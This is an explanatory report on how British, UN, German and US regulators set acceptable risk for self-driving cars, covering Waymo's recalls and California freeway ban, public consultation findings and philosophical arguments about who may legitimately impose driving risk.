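British, American and UN regulators have all chosen to set a safety floor, meaning the riskiest driving they will tolerate, and leave decisions above it to the company. A company knows how large a gap in traffic its cars accept, for example, but regulators rarely ask for the number. They could instead set a target, such as half the crash rate of human drivers, or specify how much delay a car should accept to avoid a given chance of harm.

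### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle for use without a driver if it can travel safely and legally on its own. Under the Act, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking a traffic law. Ministers decide what is acceptable and must publish a statement of safety principles to guide the decision.

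The statement must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would have been without those vehicles. The Department for Transport's June 2026 draft sets equivalence with such drivers as the minimum standard. The consultation closed on 9 September, so the final wording may differ.

British courts already use almost the same phrase. A person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply that test to one driver on one occasion, usually after something has gone wrong, but the transport secretary will have to apply it to a whole fleet before any of the cars enters service.

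Officials plan to do this mainly by looking at how a vehicle behaves. The agency that runs British driving tests has adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles, initially for use in commercial pilots. British examiners can mark learners down for undue hesitation as well as for recklessness, so a car that froze at every junction might fail for hesitation. The Dutch authority RDW is considering comparing automated lane-keeping systems with drivers good enough to start training as examiners.

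The draft contains ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with emergency services
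9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the place where they operate

The last principle also requires that if a company compares its cars with human drivers or relies on data from them, those drivers should be representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A company whose software learned by imitating ordinary San Francisco traffic would therefore struggle to justify using the same risk tolerance in London.

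None of the ten principles mentions delay or traffic flow. An engineer could follow them all and still not know whether a car should wait for a six-second gap in oncoming traffic or take a five-second one. The Highway Code only tells drivers turning across traffic to wait for a "safe gap".

### Protecting each group of road users

Under the sixth principle, a fleet's vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

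In an earlier example, robotaxis cut deaths inside cars from 60 a year to 20 but raised pedestrian deaths from 40 to 50. Officials write in the consultation that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, which would rule out that fleet. The draft principle is weaker because it forbids only a disproportionate increase. A company could argue that ten more pedestrian deaths are proportionate to 40 fewer deaths in cars.

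The result also depends on what the cars are compared with. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in seven crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have done so in about 93. If a bolder update doubled the seven to 14, pedestrians would face twice the danger they faced before the update, but still 85% less than from human drivers. The draft doesn't specify which comparison to use. The Act's second aim compares roads with and without the vehicles, which suggests that the update would be acceptable.

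### Why Britain rejected a numerical target

Some people suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Officials decided against one, partly because early British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet it. A pilot of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover 5 million miles annually. Roughly one person dies for every 200 million miles driven on British roads. By the usual rule of thumb, the pilot would need to drive 600 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than that, which would take 120 years.

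Officials also doubted that they could choose a fair benchmark. Crash rates vary between types of road, and problems with some police forces' records make local comparisons unreliable. The transport secretary must also authorise the cars before they have driven long enough for their crash rate to be known.

These are good reasons not to make authorisation depend on a crash rate, but weaker reasons not to set one that applies later, because injuries are far more common than deaths and the transport secretary must already report on the fleet's safety every year.

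They also don't apply to numbers that describe behaviour. An inspector can measure in an afternoon how much room a car leaves when it passes a cyclist. The Highway Code already recommends leaving at least 1.5 metres at speeds of up to 30 mph. That is advice for human drivers, but officials may make it close to a requirement for robotaxis by including the Code in the first principle.

### The UN draft and German law

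A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems uses nearly the same benchmark as Britain. The draft, as quoted by the Department for Transport, requires a system's safety to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers would have to use a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) to show that their system is free from unreasonable risk. They would also need a safety management system that monitors the vehicles in service. In June 2026, British officials expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

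The draft has already influenced British policy. Officials argue that a stricter national standard would add to what manufacturers must do under international rules. A shared standard makes it easier to sell the same car in many countries, but discourages any one country from demanding more caution.

German law addresses how a car should choose between people in an emergency. Since 2021, Germany has required autonomous vehicles to have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life before everything else, and if it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age. These rules answer the kind of question posed on the Moral Machine website, but they give engineers little help in deciding how long a car should wait before an ordinary turn, when waiting can avoid harm.

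### Who decides in the United States

NHTSA regulates vehicle safety, while states license drivers and write most traffic laws. No federal official has to approve a robotaxi's driving style before the car enters service. NHTSA investigates when problems appear, and a company that finds a safety defect must recall the vehicles and fix them.

A recall can still change how a fleet weighs risks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the zone, and sometimes it drove between the cones because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Waymo's remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. In the simplified planning formula from the first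 section, this amounts to raising the weight on one danger relative to others.

Two other Waymo recalls concerned when to stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Stopping in fast traffic is also risky. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for school buses but set off again before the buses had finished signalling.

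Waymo's school-bus fix may not have worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars over new cases of cars passing stopped buses, most of which happened after the company said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Recalls work best when the mistake is specific and visible. A single video can show that a car passed a school bus, but not that a fleet accepts gaps in traffic that are one second too short. NHTSA would probably need crash data to call that a defect, and a fleet might have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to produce enough.

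### California's permits

In California, a company needs a deployment permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run a driverless service. In April 2026 the state adopted new rules and gave the DMV more ways to enforce them. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to submit a safety case and satisfy the department that its system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The article's list of definitions doesn't include "unreasonable risk", so a lot depends on the department's judgement.

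The company must first test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That is too little driving to show how safe the cars are. At the human crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark, a fleet would average about 0.19 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. A fleet ten times as dangerous would have about a 15% chance of completing those miles without an injury crash. The DMV therefore has to rely heavily on the safety case.

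The company must also certify that its cars will obey traffic laws except when breaking them is "necessary to enhance the safety of the vehicle's occupants and/or other road users". Waymo's cars now cross double yellow lines to get around stopped delivery trucks. The exception would cover this if waiting behind the truck were dangerous, but not if the only benefit were a shorter trip.

A company with a permit must apply again before making certain changes, including driving on a new type of road, in a new area or at new hours, adding a vehicle model, and raising the maximum speed by more than 15 mph. Adopting a more assertive driving style isn't one of them. A company could switch from six-second gaps to five-second ones, or raise its cars' top speed by 10 mph, without applying again.

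The new rules require companies to report hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck, as well as crashes and mileage. These reports should help the DMV notice a fleet that freezes too often or brakes too late. The reports may not reveal a fleet that pulls out in front of people and makes them brake.

### Notices instead of tickets

Police in California could already pull over a robotaxi, as two officers did in San Bruno, but state law allowed them to ticket only human drivers. Since 1 July 2026, they have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The company must give the DMV details within 72 hours, or 24 if the case is serious, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. It can lose its permit for repeated or severe violations.

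The notice apparently carries no fine. Wheelfront considers this a weakness because fines deter human drivers from breaking the rules. But a large company could treat fines as a cost of saving time, as some delivery firms do with parking tickets. Losing its permit would be harder to budget for. Notices might therefore deter a company more than fines would, provided the DMV acts on them.

They apply only to illegal driving, though. A car that legally passes a cyclist with little room to spare won't receive one.

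### What cities can do

California's cities have much less power than the state. A company must tell local authorities in writing which roads its cars will use, at what times and from what date, but it doesn't need their consent. A second state body, the Public Utilities Commission, sets the terms on which companies can charge fares, as CPUC (2026) explains in its approval of a Waymo filing.

Cities have more control in emergencies, when local emergency officials can now declare an area off limits and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Robotaxis must also obey local traffic ordinances, so a city can influence them with the same signs and speed limits it uses for everyone else.

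New York State has kept robotaxis out more directly. Its law requires drivers to keep a hand on the steering wheel. A pilot programme let companies test automated cars despite this rule, but the state has allowed the programme to lapse. New Yorkers aren't exposed to a level of risk chosen by a robotaxi company, but they lose any reduction in crashes the cars would have brought. California allowed the cars and now has to decide when their driving has become too dangerous.

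### California's freeway order

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. The construction-zone problem appeared in April 2026, when six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven more entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving the next day, and Waymo's safety board decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June, and a month later *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described the return as gradual.

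The remedy did not prevent the eleven closed-lane incidents that autumn. In the last three, on 9 November, cars drove into an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Earlier that month, a Waymo had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, officers weave slowly across the lanes with their lights on. Hogan admits being confused the first time but says any driver would naturally slow down and stay behind.

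On 11 November, the California DMV ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways. It said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the incidents had come after earlier restrictions and fixes (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order applied to driverless testing as well as passenger service.

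The DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice before it restricts a permit because of an unreasonable risk, but it can act immediately if there is an "imminent hazard". The company can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. That's relevant to how dangerous the incidents were, but the DMV can act before anyone is injured. A road worker behind a line of cones relies on cars staying out, and has even less say in how much risk a robotaxi takes than a pedestrian, who can at least wait for it to pass.

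The regulator's order covered only California, but it in effect changed Waymo's service in four states, because the company stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere it had offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas affected: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted freeway rides in California, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The cars share their software, so a flaw that worried officials in California was also a reason for caution in Texas.

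On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering the whole fleet. One concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had already finished the update for that problem on 6 November. The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when Rivers reported on it on 30 November. The driverless cars were still off the freeways at that point, although Waymo planned to keep testing there with a specialist on board, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

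To return, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV hasn't announced a numerical limit, such as a maximum rate of wrong entries per million miles. It must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

California's rules also give the department a stronger power, to immediately suspend any cars subject to an open federal recall of their driving software. On a plain reading, the department could take Waymo's whole Californian fleet off the road because of the unfinished recall. This threat should encourage companies to finish their fixes quickly, but it could also make them reluctant to announce a recall before they have a fix.

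The order may have moved some of the danger to city streets, where a trip that would have used a freeway now passes more crosswalks and cyclists. The extra risk is probably small, given Waymo's record on those streets, and protecting road workers may well justify it. But officials can find an imminent hazard on freeways without first working out whether a ban makes the roads safer overall.

### What the company still decides

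The DMV changed where Waymo's cars could drive, but not how much risk they should take to save time. It can also restrict a fleet's size and speed, and the weather it drives in. But these restrictions are meant for dealing with a danger, and the rules don't describe how a fleet should drive when nothing has gone wrong.

| Authority | Main test | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (draft principles) | As safe as a careful and competent driver | A floor, with some protection for each group |
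| UN (draft regulation) | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | A floor |
| Germany | Obey traffic law and reduce harm | A floor, with a rule for unavoidable harm |
| US government | No defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk | A floor, enforced afterwards |
| California | No unreasonable risk, and obey traffic law | A floor, with limits on where and when cars drive |

Ordinary traffic rules apply to robotaxis as well as human drivers, and they specify some of the detail. But many use words such as "safe" and "reasonable", which engineers have to turn into numbers.

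| Setting | Britain | California | The company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning across traffic | Wait for a safe gap | Yield to oncoming vehicles close enough to be a hazard | How many seconds to wait for |
| Passing a cyclist | Leave at least 1.5 metres at up to 30 mph | Leave at least three feet (0.9 metres), and change lanes where possible | How much more room to leave |
| Following another car | Leave at least two seconds on faster roads | Keep a reasonable and prudent distance | How much further back to stay |
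| Speed below the limit | Suit the conditions | Suit the conditions, without needlessly blocking traffic | How far to slow down |

In the earlier example, a car that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared needs 3.9 seconds to clear the oncoming lane. That leaves 2.1 seconds to spare in a six-second gap and 1.1 seconds in a five-second one. A careful human driver might accept either gap, so both settings would probably be legal in San Francisco and London. Assertiveness is similar, in that no traffic law specifies how far a car may edge forward at a four-way stop to show that it intends to go next.

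Courts could impose more caution after a crash. In a well-known American case from 1947, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the chance of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. In the earlier cost-benefit example, the time riders lost to six-second gaps was worth slightly more than the harm those gaps prevented, so a company that chose five-second gaps would not be careless by Hand's formula. It would be careless if crashes were a little more likely to kill.

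Few courts calculate so precisely, and juries may not sympathise with a company that took a risk to save its customers eight seconds. California requires the cars to record sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision and the company to keep it for three years, so a lawyer there could show exactly how large a gap the car had accepted. The rule doesn't require the company to keep the same data when the oncoming driver brakes in time to avoid a collision.

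So if San Francisco's residents wanted six-second gaps, their city couldn't order Waymo to adopt them. It could install green arrows for turning traffic at the busiest junctions. Oncoming cars would then have to stop, so turning cars wouldn't need a gap there, but human drivers would have to wait for the arrow too.

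## What have members of the public said when consulted?

Since 2022, British officials have held two public consultations, a call for evidence and six workshops on how safe self-driving vehicles should be. Participants had clear views on who should set the standard and on how a good driver behaves. They said far less about how much delay they would accept to avoid a crash, partly because officials asked few questions about it.

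### Six workshops in three places

In a deliberative workshop, members of the public learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their views. The consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility ran six of these for the government as part of a project that lasted from December 2025 to March 2026, according to DG Cities' *Project news*. In June, the Department for Transport published the findings in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), alongside the draft safety principles.

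The organisers held one workshop for drivers and another for non-drivers in each of three places: the city of Leicester, the smaller city of Stirling, and the villages around Acle in Norfolk. In total, 45 drivers and 39 non-drivers took part.

Participants first talked about their experience of the roads. They then watched a video about automated vehicles, questioned an expert and heard about the "careful and competent" benchmark. After that, they sorted driving scenarios in groups, worked through an exercise about travelling to hospital, and compared types of safety evidence. They filled in a survey before and after the session.

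Before the workshops, 38% thought that careful and competent human driving was a reasonable benchmark for judging automated vehicles, and 45% weren't sure. Afterwards, 73% thought it was reasonable and 17% weren't sure.

Much of that increase came from people learning what "careful and competent" meant. Many initially took it to describe an ordinary driver, and most of them thought ordinary driving wasn't good enough. The organisers showed them a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above average, as a "golden standard". People accepted the benchmark only once they understood this.

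Participants still disagreed about how much higher the standard should be. In Stirling, some non-drivers thought it should mean the top 5% of drivers, while one thought half of all drivers already met it. The organisers recommended defining it as the standard of the very best drivers. The Department for Transport is more modest in its consultation on the principles, explaining that the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or drunk. Excluding those people would raise the average, but not to the standard of the very best drivers. Some of the 73% may therefore have endorsed a stricter standard than the one ministers plan to apply.

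### Behaviour instead of crash rates

When the organisers asked what careful and competent driving looks like, drivers in all three places mentioned being considerate, predictable and aware of what others might do. Non-drivers put more emphasis on staying calm and paying attention. Some wanted drivers to leave space, keep away from the pavement and not shout at pedestrians. One participant, a driving instructor for 22 years, suggested an experienced instructor as the benchmark.

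Participants rarely mentioned casualty rates, and most knew little about them. The official figures surprised and worried many of them, which suggests they had underestimated how many people are killed or seriously injured on British roads. "Clearly none of us knew the statistics earlier," said one driver in Stirling.

The casualty figures changed few people's minds. People who already thought well of British drivers found the number of casualties proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who thought badly of them found it high. A few rural non-drivers did change their answer, including one who realised that there was news of an accident on the nearby A47 almost every day.

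The Department for Transport consulted drivers and non-drivers separately, which revealed a difference that a mixed group might have hidden. Most drivers in every location thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so, and they said they felt unsafe near home because drivers were impatient. A company that consulted only drivers would get a more favourable picture of current driving than it would from people who mostly meet cars on foot.

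When participants discussed a road incident, they rarely accepted any excuse and usually said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. But anyone who knows that a crash happened can think of a precaution that would have prevented it, whereas engineers have to decide how long a car should wait before turning without knowing which turns will end badly. A non-driver in Leicester pointed out that people allow human drivers some leniency, and thought that automated cars should be given leniency too.

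Some of these descriptions are close to settings that engineers can programme, such as a rural driver's wish for "more than enough space" when passing someone. The workshops didn't produce a specific distance, so somebody still has to set one.

### Caution, delay and the trip to hospital

Several participants recognised that a car can be too careful. Drivers in Leicester said so directly, and added that a competent driver knows how much care a situation needs. Rural drivers didn't want automated vehicles to be so cautious that they frustrated everyone else, and some feared that rigid rule-following would provoke human drivers into driving unsafely.

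Other requests were for caution in some situations and assertiveness in others. Non-drivers in Stirling wanted automated vehicles to drive more slowly than people do, but also to join roundabouts without hesitating. Rural non-drivers wanted them to deviate from the Highway Code only to avoid an accident, and not to overreact to birds. A robotaxi could satisfy most of these requests whether it accepted five-second gaps in oncoming traffic or waited for six-second ones.

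The Department for Transport explains on the web page for *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) that deliberative research gives people time to "discuss trade-offs". The hospital exercise seems well suited to this, because someone on the way to hospital may have an urgent reason to hurry, while a cyclist on the same road gains nothing from the extra risk. But the published findings don't include the questions asked in this exercise or the answers, so we can't tell whether urgency made people more willing to accept risk, or whether drivers and non-drivers disagreed about it.

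### Who should set the standard

Participants in the six workshops agreed most clearly about who should set the safety standard. Nobody suggested that companies should set their own, and many objected to the idea without being asked. In the survey afterwards, 35 of 84 people said they would most trust independent certification or audits as evidence. Another 16 chose real-world crash and injury data, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver.

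A driver in Leicester worried that companies would make the service excellent at first, to get people hooked, and then let it become "diluted over the years". This fear is reasonable, because one update can change how a fleet drives. Participants expected regulators to keep checking the vehicles after approving them, and the Department for Transport's researchers recommended continuing certification.

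People who accept an invitation to a government workshop may trust the government more than others do. But participants in a separate Reed Mobility study, funded by a road charity, also wanted society rather than manufacturers to set the rules. One of them asked what would happen if the government were corrupt.

Participants seem to have assumed that a government standard would determine how the cars drive. Under the current draft principles, it would set only the minimum, and the company would still choose the gap. The workshops are therefore good evidence that people don't want companies to judge their own safety, but they don't show whether people would object to a company choosing among settings a regulator had already found acceptable.

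### Written consultations

In August 2022, the government proposed that self-driving vehicles should be as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The road-safety charity PACTS noted that the document contained just one question, about people's views on this ambition. The Department for Transport reports that 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

Several critical respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet the proposed one or that it would reduce collisions. The UK Parliament's Transport Committee called the proposal "too weak and too vague". A count of supporters and opponents can't show whether the opponents wanted more caution or less.

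The 2025 call for evidence asked 39 more detailed questions and received only 80 responses, 65 from organisations and just 15 from individuals. The organisations included 11 safety and road-user groups, nine insurers, and seven technology developers or vehicle manufacturers. The Department for Transport recorded no responses from disability groups, universities or local representative groups.

Respondents again disagreed about the safety standard. Some thought careful and competent driving was too low a standard for machines that don't get tired. Others thought it struck a reasonable balance, because a higher standard could raise costs and delay the safety benefits.

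Respondents agreed more about fairness. Of the 59 who answered, 85% wanted a safety principle on equality and fairness. Many said that every group of road users should become safer, so that one group's gains don't hide another's losses. Organisations with different interests shared this view, but the result doesn't measure public opinion, because a trade body and a single pedestrian each counted as one response.

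Respondents to the call for evidence also disagreed about data that could show how much risk a fleet takes. Many wanted the government to report near misses or events such as harsh braking, as well as crashes. Some industry respondents opposed this, arguing that such measures were neither useful nor practical for judging automated driving.

### Reed Mobility's self-driving bus

In *Self-driving but guided by people* (2023), Reed, Houghton and colleagues directly addressed the question of risk and time. They surveyed more than 2,000 people in late 2022, mostly recruited through Facebook, and analysed 1,502 responses after removing poor-quality ones. They then held two workshops in London with 15 people in total.

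Everyone was asked to imagine a driverless city bus that carried up to 12 passengers at no more than 25 mph. Survey respondents rated 30 statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). The table paraphrases five of them.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| I'd be happy for the bus to take more risks, such as using smaller gaps, to make up time after a traffic jam | 3.39 |
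| The bus should not break road rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
| The bus should break road rules to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
| The bus should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even if passengers might be injured | 6.96 |
| If a collision with another vehicle is unavoidable, the bus should put its passengers first, even at others' expense | 5.23 |

The two answers about rules are compatible. On average, respondents would let the bus break a rule for safety but not for speed, which is close to the exception in California's regulations. The workshop participants were stricter, and many said the bus must always obey the rules of the road.

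They also ranked eight priorities, including safety, trust, legality and cost. The safety of people outside the bus came first on average, just ahead of trust. One participant put these people's safety first because they "have not made a choice to use the bus".

The two groups disagreed about this, though. The first workshop's participants ranked passengers' safety above other people's, with average ranks of 2.4 and 3.6 (lower numbers mean higher priority). The second group reversed that order, with averages of 4.4 for passengers' safety and 2.1 for other people's. Each group had only seven or eight people, so a few different participants could have reversed the overall result.

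Reed and colleagues drew several "ethical red lines" from the survey and workshops. Under these, self-driving vehicles should make roads safer, follow a clear legal framework, protect all road users equally, and not take risks to save time or money. They should also share data with bodies such as insurers and the police, within privacy law. The researchers describe the red lines as their interpretation of where people broadly agreed.

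### Can a vehicle refuse to take risks to save time?

No vehicle could obey the red line about time literally. In the earlier example of a turn across traffic, even six-second gaps led to about five crashes a year. Someone who refused to accept any risk to save time would prefer seven seconds to six, then eight to seven, and would eventually want the car never to turn. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that very slow driving would reduce risk but isn't practical for an efficient transport service.

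In one workshop scenario, participants were on a bus to the theatre, stuck at a busy junction with traffic building up behind. The bus was programmed to take more risks to stay on time, and it edged slowly into the oncoming traffic. One participant, whose human-driven bus had got out of a blocked junction the same way the day before, concluded, "The bus must take some risks." Another would have edged out carefully until someone stopped, and wanted the bus to do the same. A third would not risk their life just to arrive on time.

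The red line makes more sense as a rule against taking extra risks to make up for lost time, since the survey statement was about leaving smaller gaps after a traffic jam. A company could follow it by using the same minimum gap whether or not the rider was in a hurry. This would rule out a "fast" mode that shortened the gap, but it wouldn't determine what the normal gap should be.

The wording may also have encouraged people to disagree. The statement mentioned "more risks" but not how large they were or how much time the bus would save. Respondents might have answered differently if told that each turn would be eight seconds quicker and the chance of a crash would rise by 1 in 6.7 million, or been more cautious if told that the same change would cause about eight more crashes a year across a fleet. The description of the service also promised refunds for passengers delayed by more than five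 minutes, which made lateness seem less serious.

Two other statements in the survey were closer to the everyday choice. One was that a bus should carefully edge out after a long wait if a queue had formed behind it. The other was that buses should keep up with traffic, within the speed limit, even if this increased the risk to pedestrians. Reed and colleagues don't report the average rating for either.

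They say it's unclear whether people would have answered differently about a work appointment than about the theatre. The 2026 workshops, which Reed Mobility helped run, included a hospital exercise that could have provided a similar comparison, but its results haven't been published.

Studies also differ on how much people seem to care about safety. Reed and colleagues' participants treated it as paramount. But in another survey by DG Cities, safety wasn't a priority for many respondents, according to the Department for Transport's summary. Even so, that survey found that making the vehicles safer than careful and competent drivers could greatly increase public support.

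Reed and colleagues suggest showing people simulations instead of written scenarios. If one person thought a gap was safe, the next would see a smaller one, and the researchers would continue until they found a setting that suited the community. This would produce a gap measured in seconds, which no British consultation has done so far. But people can't judge crash risk from a simulation alone, so participants would also need to know the estimated crashes and delays for each gap, and how uncertain those estimates were.

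### Who was missing

The Department for Transport's researchers say the 2026 workshops were not meant to represent the whole country. They chose to report a range of views instead of estimating how common each one was. The researchers suggest that cyclists may have different priorities from drivers and other non-drivers, but cyclists had no workshop of their own. There were also no separate workshops for disabled people, professional drivers, road workers or emergency crews. A robotaxi's caution could affect each of these groups in particular ways.

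People's comments also reflected local experience. DG Cities' *How to make self-driving cars safe* reports that, in earlier workshops, people in Southampton mostly used cars and bikes and talked about narrow roads, while Londoners talked more about public transport. In Reed and colleagues' study, one Londoner expected a bus to take more risks in London than in the countryside. Residents of different cities may therefore reasonably want different settings.

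A series of citizen dialogues on driverless mobility involved 945 people in 15 cities, but only 63 per city on average. Even if a city's 63 participants were a random sample, an evenly split answer in that city would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Consulting the same people for longer might help more than consulting more people. The 2026 participants each attended one session. An earlier British dialogue, described in *CAV public acceptability dialogue engagement report appendices*, held several workshops with a broadly representative sample. Participants gave their unprompted views before receiving more information, and specialists answered questions in the second and third workshops. People could reconsider their views between workshops, which is useful when the subject is as unfamiliar as a one-in-a-million risk.

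Britain also had no self-driving fleet operating at scale, so most participants were judging cars they had never encountered on the street. Residents of San Francisco, by contrast, had encountered Waymo's cars for years. Non-drivers in Leicester recognised that they might want less proof once the cars became familiar.

Rural non-drivers were the hardest people to recruit for the 2026 workshops. Eleven took part, short of the organisers' target of 12 to 15. The venue was in Norwich, and the journey from the villages put some people off.

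## What would make one level of risk legitimate for everyone on the road?

In 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at Waymo's test cars and slashed their tyres. One couple said a car had nearly hit their 10-year-old son. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," the mother said. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) use the case to ask what can be wrong with imposing a risk that never turns into harm.

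Her complaint is about who decided, so it would stand even if the cars were safer than Chandler's human drivers. A fleet can balance safety and delay well even if nobody with the right to set that balance chose it, just as a city council with that right could choose badly. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities of a wait time management initiative*, a study of health care in Ontario, defines legitimacy as the moral authority of the people who decide and distinguishes it from fairness, which depends on how they decide.

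### Consent

Riders consent to some risk by booking a car, but we can't treat a pedestrian's decision to go outdoors as consent when the alternative is staying in.

Asking everyone for consent wouldn't work either. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) points out that if people need actual consent to impose risks, anyone can veto anyone else's driving. Drivers can veto other people's coal fires in return, so everyone ends up blocking everyone else.

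Some philosophers appeal instead to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they bargained on fair terms. Hansson replies that nobody has shown that people with different attitudes to risk would settle on the same rule. A theorist can get agreement by assuming that they all share one attitude, but then the agreement adds nothing, because the assumption has already settled the matter.

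### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, then considers five rules for overriding it. One allows any risk outweighed by a benefit to somebody, so a factory's owners could gain while its neighbours get ill. A stricter rule allows a risk only if the exposed person gains more than they lose. That would stop nearly all traffic, since a stranger's car trip doesn't benefit the people it passes.

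He then allows people to exchange risks. Drivers can endanger each other if they all gain from being able to drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, you might put up with fumes from a factory whose products I buy, while I put up with fumes from one that supplies you. But a society could satisfy that rule by giving its dangerous jobs to a lower class that ends up barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore ends with the rule that a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

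The rule gives different results depending on whether we apply it to the whole fleet or to a single change in how the cars drive. The fleet as a whole passes, because even a pedestrian who never rides in a robotaxi benefits if the cars replace human drivers and injure far fewer pedestrians, as Waymo's have. But a switch from accepting six-second gaps in oncoming traffic to accepting five-second gaps fails when judged on its own, because it puts the same pedestrian in slightly more danger with no benefit in return.

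A company could make almost any bold setting acceptable under the rule by bundling it with the safety gains of the whole fleet. The requirement that the system be "equitable" should prevent this, because it means the pedestrian is due a fair share of the advantages. But Hansson, who calls the rule preliminary, doesn't say how large that share is.

Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that the system must not involve domination, which means being subject to a power that others can use as they please. The standard example is an enslaved person whose kind master may never interfere but could, so the enslaved person's safety depends on the master's mood. Similarly, a company whose cars drive considerately now can change that with a software update.

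Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply this idea to robotaxis in their account of ethical risk. Other road users can't stop the company from using their streets, and within traffic law it can drive there as it likes. Riders depend on the company too, but they chose to ride and the company answers to them.

This argument may apply too widely. A man throwing a frisbee in a park also puts strangers at slight risk without asking them, and so does every driver. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that such activities may involve some domination, but think the benefits usually outweigh it. They also treat domination as a matter of degree. That seems right for robotaxis, because the company can be overruled and the kind master can't. The California DMV did so when it ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways. The company's unchecked power is mostly its choice among settings that regulators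 already tolerate.

### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is right if we can justify it to others on grounds they couldn't reasonably reject. Scanlon's followers usually compare one person's objection with another's instead of adding objections up, so a million people's lost seconds can't outweigh one person's death.

Contractualists disagree about when to compare people's objections. The ex post version compares them according to how people actually fare. Someone killed by a car that took a five-second gap has a far stronger objection than any rider who would have had to wait eight more seconds for a longer one, so on this view the company must use six-second gaps. But cars taking six-second gaps occasionally kill people too, and repeating the comparison would eventually stop the car from turning at all. *Contractualism's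 (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) observes that ex post objections would make most public policy hard to justify.

The ex ante version looks at each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. In the earlier cost-benefit example, five-second gaps caused $24,000 of added harm a week to people outside the cars, or $1.56 a year for the average resident in a city of 800,000. Someone who takes 200 rides a year, with three turns each, saves 80 minutes, worth about $19.50 after subtracting the rider's own added danger.

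| | Effect of five-second gaps per year | Prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent rider | Gains $19.50 | Five seconds |
| Average resident who never rides | Loses $1.56 | Six seconds |
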